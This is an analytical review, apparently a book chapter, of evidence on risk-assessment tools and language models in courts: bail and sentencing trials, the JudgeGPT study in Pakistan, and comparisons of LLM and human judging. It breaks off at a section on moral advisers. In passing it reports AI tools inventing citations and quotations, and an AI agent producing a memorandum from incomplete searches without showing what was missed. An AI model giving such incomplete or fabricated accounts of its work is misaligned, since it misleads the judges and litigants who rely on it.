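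In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered each case as it arrived. If the number was even, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. If it was odd, the judge decided without the printout. Prosecutors could not influence the numbers, so the two groups of cases were alike on average. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The county assigned cases this way from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

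*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 of these cases. The judge went against the PSA's recommendation in just over 30 per cent of them, and when the two disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so it influenced some decisions. However, the share of mistaken decisions did not change significantly, either overall or for any racial or gender group.

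These are interim data, covering about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the trial's final report for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The interim estimates should not be treated as the trial's final results, since the remaining cases could change them. They are least reliable for small groups such as non-white women, who make up 8 per cent of the sample. They also come from the trial's first year, so they cannot show whether the judge relied on the PSA more or less as it became familiar.

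### Mistakes nobody can observe

A judge can make two kinds of mistake at a bail hearing. A false negative occurs when the judge grants a signature bond and police later arrest the person for a new crime. A false positive occurs when the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Court records show only false negatives, because nobody observes what a detained person would have done if released.

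Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Detained people might have behaved differently from released people with the same record, because the judge may have detained them for a reason missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo.

Randomising the advice gets around the problem. Let FP be the share of all cases in which the judge needlessly imposes cash bail, and TN the share in which the judge grants a signature bond and the person stays out of trouble. Together, FP and TN cover everyone who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the assignment was random, that total is the same, on average, with and without the PSA:

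FP(with) + TN(with) = FP(without) + TN(without)

FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with)

Court records contain everything on the right-hand side of the second line. Researchers therefore cannot tell how many people needlessly faced cash bail, but they can tell whether the PSA raised or lowered the number. Imai and colleagues' counts, from a slightly earlier version of the data, can serve as an example:

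| | Judge without the PSA (943 cases) | Judge with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives were 1.1 percentage points lower with the PSA, and false positives were 0.7 points lower because the share in the second row was 0.7 points higher. Together, the changes come to less than 2 points, while the margin of error on a simple comparison of these counts is about 7 points either way. The interim data therefore make a dramatic improvement unlikely but do not rule out a modest one. The judge also granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the PSA seems to have changed who faced cash bail more than how many people did.

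Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that the PSA affects what people do only through the judge's decision. This would not hold if, for example, the judge told an arrestee about a high score and the arrestee then behaved differently, so they assume that arrestees do not know whether the judge saw the PSA. They also assume that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the judge's decision in the next. If the judge learned the tool's logic from the even-numbered cases and applied it to the odd-numbered ones, the PSA would look less influential than it was.

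The definition of a "correct" decision is also narrow, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond, even if that person would pay the bail and commit the crime anyway.

### Could the tool decide alone?

The trial had no group of cases in which the PSA decided without a judge, so researchers can only calculate a range for how well it would have done. When the PSA and the judge agree, they are right or wrong together, so only their disagreements matter. Suppose they disagree in 30 cases out of 100:

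- In 24 cases, the PSA recommends cash bail but the judge grants a signature bond. Six of these people commit a new crime. The judge was wrong about those 6, and the PSA would have been wrong about the other 18.
- In 6 cases, the PSA recommends a signature bond but the judge imposes cash bail. Nobody can observe what these people would have done on a signature bond, so the PSA might have been right about all of them or none.

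Over the 30 cases, the PSA alone would have made 6 to 18 more mistakes than the judge. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not give a single number, because the outcomes in the second group would still be missing.

In the real data, even under the assumption most favourable to the PSA, it would have imposed needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate would also have been higher for non-white arrestees. The PSA and the judge did not clearly differ in how many people who then committed a new crime they would have released.

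Whether the judge did better than the PSA alone depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that the judge did better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios the result is unclear, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tested. Someone who thinks a new crime is worse than a needless cash bail therefore can't conclude from the trial that the judge did better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since overtaken, and it too was harsher than the judge.

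### Which judges override well?

The Dane County comparison tests the PSA's recommendation, including its threshold for cash bail. A tool with too strict a threshold can still be good at ranking people by risk. To test the ranking, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge in a large mid-Atlantic city with that city's tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the paper estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 with the lowest scores. Judges do worse in this comparison if they are worse than the tool at predicting misconduct, but not if they are simply more lenient than its designers.

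They also had to deal with selective labels, because a defendant's behaviour on release can be observed only if a judge releases them. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone, so their defendants' behaviour indicates what the people detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

At the judges' existing release rates, overriding the tool raised misconduct (missing court or an arrest for a new crime) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the tool, which is evidence that judges and the tool can complement each other, though the study covered only 62 judges.

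The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so nobody could have told them apart by their override rates. They differed in how they used facts the tool did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

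These findings are compatible with the Dane County trial, because the tools and courts were different and a tool that ranks people well may still recommend cash bail too often. The findings also suggest that no single rule about overrides will suit every judge, because banning overrides would improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the best judges.

### Mercy for the young in Virginia

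Bail law in that city requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing has other purposes, so a low risk of reoffending may not be the judge's main concern. Garrett and Monahan (2020) note in *Judging Risk* that Virginia was the first state to build risk scores into its sentencing guidelines. In the early 2000s, its courts began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores, though the judge still chose the sentence.

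Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose risk scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Since the two groups were otherwise nearly the same, the recommendation probably caused the difference. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

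Incarceration did not fall overall, because people with higher scores received longer sentences than before. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Much of the explanation lies in how judges treated young people. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raises the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. Judges often followed that tradition rather than the score. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points and their sentences became 12 per cent longer, both relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been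 15 percentage points and 53 per cent.

The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the judges' departures as systematic and "suggestive of alternative objectives". It estimates that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences. An earlier, well-known simulation of bail decisions suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. If some of the judges' apparent mistakes were mercy towards the young, such simulations overstate how much a court could gain without giving up something it values.

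### Race and departures

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that risk scores changed racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high score.

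Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a second study, led by the management scholar Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. Recommending an alternative to jail increased low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16 per cent for drug crimes, 11 per cent for fraud and 6 per cent for larceny. The recommendations also narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences. But judges rejected them more often for Black offenders, who received alternatives 6 per cent less often than similar white offenders and spent about a month longer in jail on average.

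Ho also reports that about 14 per cent of offenders reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with 25.71 per cent when the judge incarcerated them anyway. He concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending, but the figures do not establish this, because judges may have jailed the people who seemed most dangerous for reasons the score did not capture. If so, those people would have reoffended more often whatever their sentence, and the gap would be a sign that judges were overriding the tool in the right cases. Stevenson and Doleac found that incarceration in Virginia reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which also counts against the idea that jail caused the extra reoffending.

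### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

Some judges rarely use the risk tools they are given. In July 2020 Pennsylvania introduced an instrument that adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions and sorts people into low, typical and high risk of a new conviction. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 of the state's criminal court judges. Only two said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected what they did. Judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The state's sentencing commission, which built the instrument, also found no sign of an effect in its own data.

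The commission's response to critics made the instrument less useful. The commission received more than 100 public comments, most of them hostile, and many warned of racial bias. The law required the commission to produce a tool, so it kept the project but removed the most controversial parts. An earlier version would have shown judges the score. The final version shows only the words "Additional Information" when someone's risk is low or high, to suggest that the judge order a background report before sentencing.

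Judges had little reason to act on this suggestion. They had settled habits about when to order a report, and nearly half did not find the reports helpful, since in many counties they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could take 60 days or longer, so ordering one might keep a low-risk person in jail for weeks before a minor sentence.

Many judges did not know what the instrument was or where to find it. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training programme. One judge called a supervisor during the interview with Pruss to check that the instrument existed. Another was logged in to an online training session for judges while being interviewed.

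About half the judges worried that a number would hide a defendant's humanity. Some worried about racial bias, and several thought their own experience was a better guide. One said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Pruss found these worries were usually secondary. Most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing, and some who supported other risk tools ignored this one. One judge preferred the more detailed assessment the county's probation officers already provided.

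Psychologists usually attribute algorithm aversion to people's lack of confidence in the algorithm, but that explanation does not fit this case well. The term itself is also doubtful here, because nobody has shown that following Pennsylvania's instrument would have improved sentencing. Pruss cites the episode in arguing that risk scores should be abolished because they use resources without changing sentences. The episode is good evidence against paying for this instrument but weaker evidence against risk scores in general, because opponents had already removed most of what might have influenced a judge.

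### Public defenders and the sentence predictor

Public defenders, the state-provided lawyers for people who cannot afford one, might seem more likely to welcome a prediction tool, because they must often advise a client whether to accept a plea bargain without knowing what sentence a trial would bring. *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, carried an appeal for a defenders' office to test software that estimated the range of likely outcomes from facts such as the offence and the client's record. The software's developers hoped it would help less experienced lawyers recognise a bad offer and help any lawyer convince a sceptical client that an offer was good.

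In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) gave public defenders an algorithm that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the algorithm was more accurate than they were. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing.

Interviews and a prediction quiz pointed to three reasons. The lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked for a benefit they doubted. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they knew about the client, even though it predicted better than they did. Ethical questions about the design also reduced trust, such as whether a developer should use a client's race. If Black clients have received harsher sentences, leaving race out could make the forecast too optimistic, while including it could make a discriminatory sentence seem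 normal.

Workload may help explain the first reason. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), which draws on interviews with people who work in public defence, cites caseloads of up to 525 misdemeanours per lawyer in Utah and up to 1,000 clients per lawyer in parts of Louisiana. A lawyer with only a few hours per client may not want to spend any of them learning new software, even if it would save time later.

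The defenders come closer to algorithm aversion than Pennsylvania's judges do, since they passed up forecasts that were better than their own. But a more accurate forecast does not guarantee a better plea bargain, because a prosecutor may refuse to improve an offer however well the defender understands it. So few defenders used the software that the experiment could not show whether ignoring it hurt their clients.

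### Error, bias or mercy?

When a judge departs from a risk score, the judge may have misjudged the risk, treated the defendant worse because of race, or pursued a legitimate aim that the tool leaves out. Court records usually show that the judge and the tool disagreed, but not why. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call one part of this difficulty the omitted payoff problem, which arises when researchers treat a sentence purely as a prediction and overlook punishment and deterrence.

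Angelova and colleagues' comparison can identify errors where judges must by law consider only risk. It is less useful in sentencing, where judges may also consider a defendant's youth. A judge who releases a 19-year-old because of his age and jails a safer 45-year-old will have more reoffending at the same release rate. The comparison cannot distinguish this judge from one who cannot tell who is dangerous.

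An experiment could test whether judges are lenient towards young defendants out of mercy or because they underestimate the risk. A court could show some judges, chosen at random, how strongly youth predicts reoffending. Those who had underestimated the risk should become stricter, while those showing mercy should go on as before and be able to explain why. Virginia's judges received the scores and still favoured the young, which suggests mercy, but many may not have known how much age contributed to a score.

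To detect bias, researchers can check whether judges are equally lenient toward Black and white defendants of the same age with similar records and scores. A difference does not prove bias, because the judge may have known something that the records omit. A further test is to compare reoffending among defendants who only just qualified for leniency. If judges hold Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants in this group should reoffend less often than the white defendants. If judges are responding to real differences in risk, the rates should be about equal.

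Judges may also agree with a tool without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. Scores can justify leniency too. Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that could only recommend longer sentences, yet their sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political protection. A judge who releases someone who then reoffends can expect more criticism than one who jails someone needlessly, and a low score lets the judge share the blame.

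Written reasons would make these motives easier to examine, especially if judges gave reasons both when they followed a score and when they departed from it. Researchers could then check whether a judge who cites youth as a reason for mercy applies that reason consistently.

None of this evidence can determine how much extra crime a court should accept to spare young people from prison. Virginia's legislature could decide that openly, for example by setting a more generous cutoff for defendants under 23. A young person's chance of leniency would then depend less on which judge heard the case, and judges would have less reason to depart from the recommendation because of age.

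## JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

A language model can explain the law, summarise a file and draft the judgment, so it can influence a case at many more points than a risk score, which gives the judge one number. In Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran the first large trial of such a tool in a national court system (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). They gave trial judges a chatbot called JudgeGPT and studied how the judges used it and how many cases their courts resolved.

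### The tool and the trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. Its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82 per cent of them in the trial courts. Judges in these courts hear witnesses and establish the facts, and they have little help with research or drafting.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which newer models have surpassed. When a judge types a question, the software searches 128,292 Pakistani rulings and 943 statutes by keyword. It sends the model the question and the ten best-matching passages, and the model writes an answer with footnotes linking to them. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only the cases it has received.

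This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives judges something to check but does not stop a model from making things up. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, cite an evaluation in which leading commercial AI tools for legal research gave false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time, despite claims that retrieval would eliminate invented sources.

The trial included 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered. Mehmood and colleagues divided them into three groups:

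| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Generic training only | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Both courses had six lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The lecturers warned them about bias and invented citations. This group is so large because the judicial academy wanted as many judges as possible to take the targeted course.

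### Training and use

Mehmood and colleagues report a fourfold difference in use forty weeks after judges got access. Those with targeted training had sent more than 200 messages each on average, and those with generic training fewer than 50. Access alone therefore did not make most judges regular users.

Some of the difference came from the targeted course's homework, which required judges to use the tool, and from its technical support. The generic course offered neither. Homework cannot explain all of the difference, because the gap kept widening after the three-week course ended. Judges in every group also knew that the most engaged 1 per cent would win a trip to a symposium in Zurich.

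JudgeGPT has since lost most of its monthly users, who include judges and other account holders. Their number fell from a peak of 692 in March 2025 to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. Some may have moved to better commercial chatbots. In the follow-up survey, 55 per cent of the judges without JudgeGPT said they frequently used generative AI in their work, so the trial did not compare judges who had AI with judges who had none.

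### What judges asked for

Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to sort the judges' conversations by task. The table gives the average across 805 judges:

| What the judge asked JudgeGPT to do | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Answer a general question about the law | 40% |
| Improve text the judge had already written | 17% |
| Write new text, such as a bail order | 15% |
| Find statutes or earlier rulings | 12% |
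| Say how a particular case should be decided | 8% |
| Summarise a document or answer questions about it | 4% |
| Anything else, including translation | 5% |

Targeted training moved judges away from asking general legal questions and towards improving text and summarising documents, as the lecturers had encouraged. A judge can see at once whether a grammar edit has kept the meaning of a text, but may have to redo the research to check the answer to an open legal question.

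The researchers also classified what role the judge gave the tool. In about 55 per cent of conversations, the judge wanted information. In 17 per cent, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted the tool to write or correct the text. In 18 per cent, the judge handed over a substantial part of the work by asking JudgeGPT to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the opinion from little more than the facts. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?"

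Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most conversations, but nearly a fifth of them is a large share for the use that courts worry about most. The logs record what judges asked but not what they did with the answers, so a judge who requested a ruling may have rejected it. Trained judges more often decided first and then asked for the text, but the researchers do not claim that training led judges to delegate fewer decisions.

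The trial also did not establish that training keeps false citations out of judgments. Mehmood and colleagues counted the statutes and precedents cited in each judgment, but did not report whether those sources existed and supported the point they were cited for. Someone could still check the citations in the roughly 4,000 judgments they collected.

### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases for each district and not for each judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then compared how the number of resolved cases changed in districts with higher and lower shares. Their estimate is

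additional cases per year = 9,239 × share of judges trained

In the median district the share was 20 per cent, which gives 1,848 additional cases, or 6.3 per cent of the 29,200 an average district resolves in a year.

This result is based only on the 487 judges in the first course and one year of data after it. It does not compare the three groups, because the other two received their courses in 2025 and the court statistics end in 2024. The trial therefore cannot show whether judges with targeted training resolved more cases than judges with access alone.

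The size of the effect is also hard to believe. An average district has about 20 judges, so a share of 20 per cent means four trained judges, each of whom would have to resolve about 462 more cases a year. Mehmood and colleagues make the same calculation and arrive at 38.5 more cases a month, a rise of a third. But between March and August 2024, when few judges outside the first group had the tool, there were only about ten conversations a month per account, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four additional resolved cases. A judge might reuse one good template many times, but an average gain this large probably has other causes as well.

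The national rise in case closures is one possible alternative explanation for JudgeGPT's estimated effect. Pakistan's courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. Even at face value, the estimate for JudgeGPT explains only about 14 per cent of that rise. The analysis allows for changes that affected all districts equally, but if a campaign to clear old cases was stronger in districts with many trained judges, its effect would look like an effect of the tool.

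Such a coincidence is possible because the trial randomized which volunteers received the first course, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. A district with many enthusiastic judges would tend to have a high share of trained judges, and might have been improving anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no clear differences between high-share and low-share districts before the trial. They also accounted for the number of judges and vacancies, but they do not mention accounting for the number of volunteers.

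The paper's summary statistics give the highest share of trained judges in any district as 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a mistake in the table, but if the same figures went into the main calculation, a few extreme districts could have determined the result. However, the estimate stayed positive whichever region the researchers left out. An alternative calculation using the number of trained judges instead of the share also showed an increase, but with a much wider margin of error.

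JudgeGPT's infrastructure cost an average of $2.73 a month for each registered user. The researchers estimate that every dollar spent on running it saves about $38.50 in judges' salaries. This assumes that the productivity gain is real and that the courts would employ fewer judges as a result. Pakistan has so few judges and such a backlog that its courts would more likely use any extra capacity to hear cases sooner, which could still be well worth the cost.

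### Appeals and the quality of judgments

The appeal rate did not rise, as it might have if judges had resolved cases faster by being careless. At the median share of trained judges, it fell by less than 0.2 per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19, and the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

This is mildly reassuring, but people appeal only if they are willing and able to, so the absence of an appeal does not show that the decision was right. A tenant who cannot afford another hearing may accept a bad judgment. A losing party may also think an appeal is hopeless because the judgment is well written, even if its reasoning is wrong. The rate at which higher courts overturn the decisions would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those results to take several years.

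The researchers also compared judgments each judge wrote before and after the course. The language model GPT-5-mini preferred the later judgment in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42 per cent for judges without JudgeGPT. The comparison covers only 259 judges, who submitted the judgments themselves as part of the course, and the difference is not clearly distinguishable from chance. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with the model about 71 per cent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A shared preference for polished prose could account for some of that agreement.

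The published results do not support the conclusion that AI is safe with training and harmful without it. The estimate for judges who had access to JudgeGPT but only generic training is positive and very imprecise, so it cannot show whether their judgments got better or worse. The paper's ethics appendix nevertheless refers to a "deterioration in quality when AI is used without training".

None of these measures tests moral judgement. The researchers looked for sexist or pro-Muslim language in the judgments and found no clear change. They did not report whether judges with JudgeGPT granted bail more often, gave different sentences or favoured different kinds of litigant. The results therefore would not show whether a court had become harsher while resolving more cases and writing better prose.

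### How the trial differed from its plan

The trial's design changed considerably. The original registered plan, which Mehmood and colleagues reprint, was to divide about 800 judges into two groups, one of which would get AI tools and training while the other waited. A later plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (30 October 2024), describes how demand from judges expanded the trial. In February 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 979 judges to start at once or wait until September. In October they randomly divided another 580 judges among three groups: the targeted course, the generic course with access and the generic course without it.

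None of the first 979 judges could have ended up in either generic group, although the July 2026 paper describes a single trial with three groups. Comparing all 1,197 judges in the targeted group with the other two groups therefore mixes early volunteers with later ones. The two waves differed in their confidence in legal research, which the first rated at about 6.7 out of 10 and the second at about 6.2.

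The cleanest comparison of the three groups uses only the 580 judges in the second wave. Among them, judges with targeted training were 8 percentage points more likely than those without JudgeGPT to say they used generative AI frequently, with a standard error of 7 points. The paper's main estimate, which includes the first wave, is 13 points and statistically significant. The second-wave estimate is less precise because the groups are smaller, so it is unclear whether the training changed judges' general habits as much as the main estimate suggests.

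The wait-list design would also have allowed a direct test of productivity, because from March to September 2024, 487 judges had the tool and 492 similar volunteers did not. If the researchers had obtained the number of cases each judge resolved in those months, they could have compared the two groups without relying on district averages. The paper instead counts both groups as having received targeted training.

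The main outcome changed as well. The original plan mentions backlogs and disposal rates among the project's aims, but the only outcomes it lists are participation, use of the tool, the text of judgments, and judges' views and expectations about AI and productivity. The October document gives the smallest difference in course attendance that the researchers could detect with the first 979 judges, and does not name court output as an outcome. Mehmood and colleagues say they added the court statistics later because these were not available when they registered the trial. This explanation is reasonable, but the 6.3 per cent figure still deserves less confidence than a result whose method the researchers had fixed in advance.

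### Does a draft leave the judgement with the judge?

A draft influences a judge less visibly than a recommendation does. When the tool in Dane County recommended cash bail, the judge knew it was a recommendation, and researchers could count how often the judge went against it. A draft order contains no separate recommendation to override. Whoever or whatever wrote it has already chosen which facts to mention first, which argument to answer in full and which precedent governs the case, and a judge could rewrite half the sentences without changing any of those choices.

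The model's influence on a decision depends largely on when the judge asks for a draft. A judge who has read the file, decided to grant bail and settled the reasons can use the model mainly to write up the order. If the judge instead pastes in the police report and asks for an order, they see one version of the case before forming a view of it. In both cases, the judge signs the order and is formally responsible for it. JudgeGPT's logs show fairly well which of these uses took place, which is a good reason for courts to keep such records.

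Summaries and research can influence a case in the same way. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent, Claude Fable 5, to find out whether a US agency had answered the public's objections to a rule change. In 18 minutes, the agent searched a collection of 88,800 comments and wrote a memorandum with precise citations. But it had retrieved only the top ten results each time, according to its record of the search. A judge who read only the memorandum could not have known which objections were missing.

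They also had a model write questions for judges to ask at a hearing. The questions gave each issue about as much weight as the lawyers' briefs had, whereas judges often ask about what the lawyers avoided. This might hurt litigants with weak lawyers most, because a model that follows the briefs will tend to pass over what the lawyer failed to argue.

Software design can make these problems better or worse. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that the interface shapes how judges use a model's text. A tool could, for example, prompt the judge for a decision and main reasons before drafting an order, or list the parts of the file that its summary left out. JudgeGPT's footnotes help judges check what an answer includes, but not whether the search missed a relevant ruling.

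Researchers could measure the effect of drafts directly by giving three groups of judges the same file, with a draft that grants bail for one group, a draft that refuses it for another, and no draft for the third. If drafting help left the decision to the judge, the three groups would grant bail about equally often.

### Precedent and sympathy

A draft's influence matters more if the model tends to produce different decisions from judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had conducted with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetically the materials portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

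The human judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did the opposite, as had law students in the original experiment. Posner and Saran tried various instructions but could not make the model behave more like the judges. JudgeGPT runs on models from the same family as GPT-4o, although its instructions and legal database might change how it behaves.

The model arguably did better. A defendant's chances should not depend on how sympathetic someone makes them look, and sympathy often goes to people who resemble the judge. If the appeal depended on a question of law, the judges let an irrelevant fact affect their answer. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner, says the pattern held in further experiments. In one experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, human judges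 were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

The other reading is that judges have gained something from experience, including having to send people to prison, that the students and the model lack even with the rules available to them. Rules cannot anticipate every case, and a judge who sees that a precedent would lead to a cruel result may be right to look for a lawful way around it.

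The experiment does not show which of these readings is right, because it measured what influenced the judges and not whether it should have. Which is right probably depends on the task. Sympathy is a poor guide to which jurisdiction's law applies, but in sentencing it may draw attention to facts that a judge is entitled to consider, such as youth, which Virginia's judges treated as a reason for leniency. A model that gives such facts little weight would be a better assistant for choosing the applicable law than for sentencing.

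Other models also appear to be more consistent than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own. The study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

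This conclusion depends on using the judges' average sentence as a proxy for the right one. Suppose three judges give sentences of 4, 6 and 8 years. The average is 6 years, and the judges' sentences differ from it by a mean of 1.3 years. A model that gives everyone 5 years differs from it by 1 year, so it counts as more accurate even though it may not have considered anything about the case. If all the judges are too harsh, a model that matches their average is too harsh as well.

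Smaller variation still helps a defendant whose sentence would otherwise depend on which judge was sitting that day. But the study measures how much sentences vary and does not test the effect of sympathy, so it cannot show whether newer models are as unaffected by sympathy for a defendant as GPT-4o was. Researchers would have to repeat Posner and Saran's experiment with current models to find out.

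### AI in other courts

Judges elsewhere already use these tools, mostly without a trial to test them. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60 per cent had used generative AI in their judicial work (LawSites, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). Only 22.4 per cent used it weekly or daily, mainly for legal research (Bloomberg Law, *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, 2026). More than three-quarters of the sample did not respond, so the true figures could be quite different, particularly if judges interested in AI were more willing to answer.

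Some federal judges are trying out AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Mistakes in these tasks can be serious. Ho and Martin describe two federal judges who acknowledged that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing invented material. One order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and stated that motions to dismiss had failed when they had succeeded.

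Courts' rules on AI vary in strictness. Pakistan's Supreme Court has said that judges who use JudgeGPT must verify its references and preserve human oversight. In the United States, a task force of the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 cautioning against delegating core judicial functions to AI. California's statewide rule lets each court prohibit generative AI. About 20 per cent of the federal judges in the survey formally ban AI in their chambers, 18 per cent discourage it and nearly a quarter have no official policy.

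A duty to verify references addresses false citations, but not a draft that cites real cases and omits the strongest argument for the losing side. A ban on delegating core functions could cover such a draft, but courts would have to decide whether choosing the facts for a summary is a core function. A complete ban on AI avoids both problems but loses any benefit, and Ho and Martin doubt it would stop a curious judge from using a chatbot on a personal phone. They also think judges who never use AI will find it harder to spot its mistakes in lawyers' work.

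Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They are replying to judges and scholars who ask models what a disputed word in a contract or statute means. Ho and Martin cite research in which small changes in the wording of such a question altered the answer. A judge could therefore get the meaning they wanted by rephrasing the question, perhaps without realising it.

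South Korea's Supreme Court is spending more than $7 million to build its own sentencing model, trained on internal court data. Ho and Martin think American courts lack the technical capacity to do this. They propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges could give several companies' models the same question and compare the answers with known results. The system could start with public records, and it would log which model version produced each answer, since an update might change the answer a month later.

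## Language models as moral advisers

Some judges in Pakistan's trial asked JudgeGPT how they should decide a case, which is often partly a moral question. Philosophers were designing software for moral questions before chatbots could discuss them fluently. One of their designs works out what the user's own principles require, while another tests the user's reasoning.

A hospital bed can serve as an example for both. Suppose a doctor at a public hospital has one free intensive care bed and two patients who need it:

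| | Patient A, aged 45 | Patient B, aged 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the bed | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of survival without it | 60% | 10% |
| Years of life expected after survival | 35 | 10 |

### An adviser that applies the user's principles

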